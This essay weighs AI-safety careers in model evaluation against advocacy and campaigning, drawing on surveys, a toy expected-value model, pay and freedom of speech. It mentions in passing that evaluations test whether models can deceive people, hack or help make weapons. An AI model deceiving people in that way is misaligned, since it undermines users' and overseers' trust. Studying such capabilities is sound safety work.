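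This appears to be the survey that organisers ran in February 2026 before the Summit on Existential Security, a private meeting of people who work on AI and other threats to human survival. They published the answers of the 59 attendees who agreed to publication. Respondents chose up to three areas that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy, general policy work and pressure on companies ranked near the top. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which came tenth out of 14.

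The sample was small and far from random. One researcher objected that the organisers had chosen people partly for their existing views, and guessed that those invited represented about 30% of thinking on AI safety. He also complained that some had read influential memos before answering, though an organiser thought many had answered before reading them. Other critics said the core group left out the circles around PauseAI and MIRI, so the result probably doesn't just reflect campaigners favouring their own work.

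Two other sources agree with the survey. Michael Dickens reviewed 34 areas of work and 77 organisations for the research group Rethink Priorities and found that communication and efforts to get policies implemented were neglected. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* argues the same from experience, but its author, who runs a think tank that does this kind of work, tells readers to discount the argument for that reason.

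*Expert Survey* asked 53 experts to rate 105 areas of technical safety and security research for importance and for the chance of progress. Tests of whether models can deceive people, hack or help to make weapons were among the most promising. The survey didn't compare these areas with lobbying, so someone could accept all of these findings and still conclude that AI safety needs more advocates, and that a researcher who isn't suited to advocacy should consider evaluations.

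"Advocacy" also covers more than campaigns to stop AI. 80,000 Hours lists seven leading organisations, including Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which mostly lobby for safeguards. The list omits ControlAI, MIRI and PauseAI. It does include the Future of Life Institute, which organised a petition to prohibit superintelligence, but the list as a whole supports lobbying for safeguards more than joining a campaign for a ban.

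Much of this evidence also predates the attack on Hugging Face. By October 2026 lawmakers were asking for meetings that campaigners had once struggled to get. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Mowshowitz quotes MIRI's Nate Soares on a meeting that was planned with one member of Congress but drew about six. They asked basic questions such as "How much time do we have?" A researcher who understands time horizons could answer that better than most lobbyists. But demand for evaluators rose in the same months, as the largest AI companies promised to work with them. It is no longer obvious which side has the greater shortage of people.

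### Why a neglected field may be a poor fit

How much good a researcher would do depends on their skill at the work as well as on how few people do it. Suppose that an average employee does four times as much good in a campaign as in an evaluation organisation, because so few people campaign. A researcher who would be an average evaluator but only a fifth as effective as an average campaigner would still do more good in evaluation.

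80,000 Hours therefore rates advocacy "sometimes recommended", meaning it will be the best option for some people who suit it especially well. A good advocate works out who makes a decision and whom that person listens to, then predicts which message will persuade them. Advocates also need warmth, a thick skin and patience with small gains. People who dislike adapting their message to an audience that doesn't share all their views probably won't enjoy the job. One expert told 80,000 Hours, "I'd rather you meet 50 people in DC than write 50 pages", but many researchers would prefer the writing.

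Some campaigns have little use for research skills. If new graduates can run ControlAI's briefings as well as Miotti and colleagues believe, an experienced engineer who joined to brief lawmakers would mostly do work that a graduate could do for less money. The engineer might contribute more by working on a legal definition of superintelligence or on ways to check that countries obey a treaty. A technical background can make a campaigner more credible, but some advocates told 80,000 Hours that applicants overestimate how much expertise the work requires.

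A poor campaigner can also do harm. Lawmakers and their staff have little time, and 80,000 Hours warns that one badly run meeting could make them less willing to see other groups. Evaluators make mistakes too, but their colleagues can catch many of them before publication. But 80,000 Hours thinks that people who are too cautious can also do harm, for example by playing down a serious danger.

Even someone with the right temperament may struggle to find a full-time job, because the market is small and employers often want political experience. 80,000 Hours suggests that people without that experience spend a year working for a legislator, in public relations or on another cause. It thinks working as a government or legislative staffer prepares people best.

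### An invented example

A simple calculation can show how much the choice depends on a few guesses. All the numbers in this example are invented. It assumes that each kind of work either leads to a decision that reduces the risk of catastrophe, does harm of the same size, or has no effect. The net benefit of one more hire is

s × c × (p − q)

where p is the chance of success, q is the chance of harm, c is the change in risk and s is the hire's share of the effect. The harm from evaluation is a legitimacy cost. The harm from campaigning is a backlash against regulation.

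| | Evaluation | Campaigning |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success (p) | 10% | 2% |
| Chance of harm (q) | 5% | 1% |
| Change in risk (c) | 2 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Hire's share (s) | 0.5% | 2% |
| Expected benefit | 10 in a million | 20 in a million |
| Expected harm | 5 in a million | 10 in a million |
| Net reduction in risk | 5 in a million | 10 in a million |

A 10% chance that evaluation cuts the risk by two percentage points amounts to an average cut of 0.2 points. One more researcher contributes 0.5% of that, or ten in a million, and the possible harm from lending legitimacy to AI developers cancels half of this contribution. Campaigning is less likely to succeed but would reduce the risk more if it did, and one more researcher would contribute a larger share because campaign groups have fewer staff.

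If a catastrophe would kill eight billion people, reducing its probability by even five in a million would save 40,000 lives on average.

Campaigning comes out ahead by a factor of two, but that result is easy to reverse. The two jobs tie if the hire adds 1% to the campaign instead of 2%, which could easily happen if the researcher is a mediocre lobbyist. Evaluation has no net benefit if the chance that it does harm by legitimising AI development is 10% instead of 5%. Campaigning has none if the chance of a backlash is 2% instead of 1%.

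Nobody knows any of these numbers to within a factor of two. For example, the evidence that evaluations do harm by making AI development look legitimate is mostly anecdotal. The calculation is therefore more useful for finding out where two people disagree than for choosing a job. Someone who thinks evaluations reassure politicians will choose a higher q for evaluation, and someone who thinks a pause is impossible will choose a lower p for campaigning.

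The model also leaves out partial success, as when a campaign for a ban helps to win a licensing law. The harm need not be as large as the benefit, and a backlash might affect every group that works on AI safety. The model has the two jobs as separate, although a campaigner can use an evaluator's finding to win a law. It also omits what the researcher might learn from the job, what they could donate from their salary and how soon each kind of work would have an effect.

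### Freedom to speak

Confidentiality rules limit what evaluators can say about AI companies. Evaluators also have to protect secrets that outsiders may want. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen an access key for public models and later probed its systems. It believes neither incident exposed sensitive information.

These duties don't require evaluators to hide their opinions about the danger. Barnes, for example, spoke openly about the risk of an AI takeover in her 80,000 Hours interview. But an employee may have less freedom to speak than a chief executive like Barnes, and a civil servant at the UK institute has even less.

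Campaigners can say publicly that they fear extinction, but they have to keep to a message. ControlAI considers it a failure if staff spend time promoting other concerns about AI, such as job losses or autonomous weapons. PauseAI's local groups refer regional media enquiries to their national teams, which pass important ones to the communications director. A researcher who wants to be free to publish doubts or change their mind in public might find a campaign more restrictive than an evaluation organisation.

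People at AI companies often have the least freedom to speak publicly. In autumn 2026, Palisade Research released interviews with current and former AI company staff about extinction risk. Mowshowitz says such interviews tend to feature former employees, because company culture discourages current ones from talking and they sometimes lack permission. Robert O'Callahan quit his job at Google, where he worked on chips to make AI faster and cheaper, because he thought AI was already progressing too fast.

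### Pay and career prospects

Evaluators usually earn far more than campaigners. METR says its base salaries are competitive with those at top AI labs, and the lowest salary it advertises is more than twice the most that ControlAI offered its London policy adviser. Miotti and colleagues say that many ControlAI staff have given up much higher pay in the private sector. With $50 million a year, they would pay senior staff about $350,000, which is within METR's range.

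Irreplaceable offered organisers $2,000 a week, according to Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign*, an article hostile to the group. That would be $104,000 a year, though the article doesn't say how long the jobs would last. Maxime Fournes worked full-time for PauseAI without pay for two years, which people with children or debts often can't do.

High pay has a disadvantage for someone who is unsure about evaluation work. A researcher who takes out a large mortgage on a METR salary may find it harder to leave if they later agree with Gabriel Alfour that the work does harm.

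Moving from evaluation to campaigning is probably easier than moving the other way. Lawmakers and journalists tend to value technical experience, and Kokotajlo and Krueger both became more outspoken after leaving technical organisations. An engineer who campaigned for three years would have missed several generations of AI models. A company might also refuse to let a well-known protester work there as an evaluator. 80,000 Hours warns that government and congressional employers will look closely at an applicant's social media. These barriers are not absolute, since METR has hired people with backgrounds in policy and nonprofits.

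That gives someone who can't decide a reason to try evaluation first, but it is a weaker reason for someone who expects dangerous AI within a few years and can't spend those years preparing. In the February survey, the median respondent gave a 25% chance that AI able to fully automate more than 90% of the jobs that existed in 2025 would arrive by 2030, and a 50% chance that it would arrive by 2033. The survey came before the events that made many experts more alarmed.

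A writer on AI careers has argued that people can get about ten times more influence by first building their skills, an organisation or a movement. If so, preparing would be worthwhile unless the chance of finishing too late was above 90%, ignoring any good the person could do in the meantime. But few people can count on a tenfold gain. If preparation only doubled someone's influence, it would not be worthwhile if the chance of being too late was above 50%.

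People can also campaign while they prepare. A PauseAI organiser tells people not to rule out a PhD just because AI is advancing quickly. Doctoral students have some authority and flexible hours, and are surrounded by other students they could recruit.

### Ways to combine the two

An evaluator could support campaigns by donating. Someone who earned $395,000 at METR and gave away a quarter of their pre-tax salary would cover about a third of the $300,000 that PauseAI needs each year to survive. That donation, $98,750, would be slightly too small for ControlAI, which isn't set up to take gifts below $100,000. Working at METR and donating has an advantage when METR is short of engineers and PauseAI is short of money.

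Researchers could also volunteer. 80,000 Hours suggests helping a grassroots group or an election campaign for a few hours a week, so people can find out whether they like the work before they leave a job. ControlAI says about 2,000 supporters have agreed to spend five minutes a week on small tasks. PauseAI wants advice from specialists, so a researcher might help it check its claims without becoming an organiser.

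An evaluation organisation may object to its staff donating publicly to PauseAI or speaking at a march, particularly if they test models from a company the campaign is targeting.

A researcher could also do technical work for a campaign. MIRI's proposed treaty would need people who can estimate how much computing power is dangerous and design ways to detect secret training. This work suits someone who agrees with the demand for a halt but would be unhappy lobbying full-time.

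### Questions to ask before accepting a job

An applicant to an evaluation organisation could ask:

- If the applicant turned the job down, would the organisation hire someone else or leave the post empty?
- Which decision by a company or government did its work change in the past year, and how does it know?
- Who can stop it from publishing a finding, and has anyone done so?
- What would it do if a company ignored a serious warning?
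- What may employees say in public about AI companies, and which restrictions continue after they leave?
- May they donate to a campaign, sign an open letter or join a march?

An applicant to a campaign could ask:

- How many months of salaries can it pay with the money it already has?
- What exactly does it want governments or companies to do, and would it accept less?
- What would a researcher do there that a new graduate couldn't?
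- Which result over the next six months would persuade it to change its approach?
- May employees publicly disagree with its message?
- How does it respond if allies or supporters break the law?
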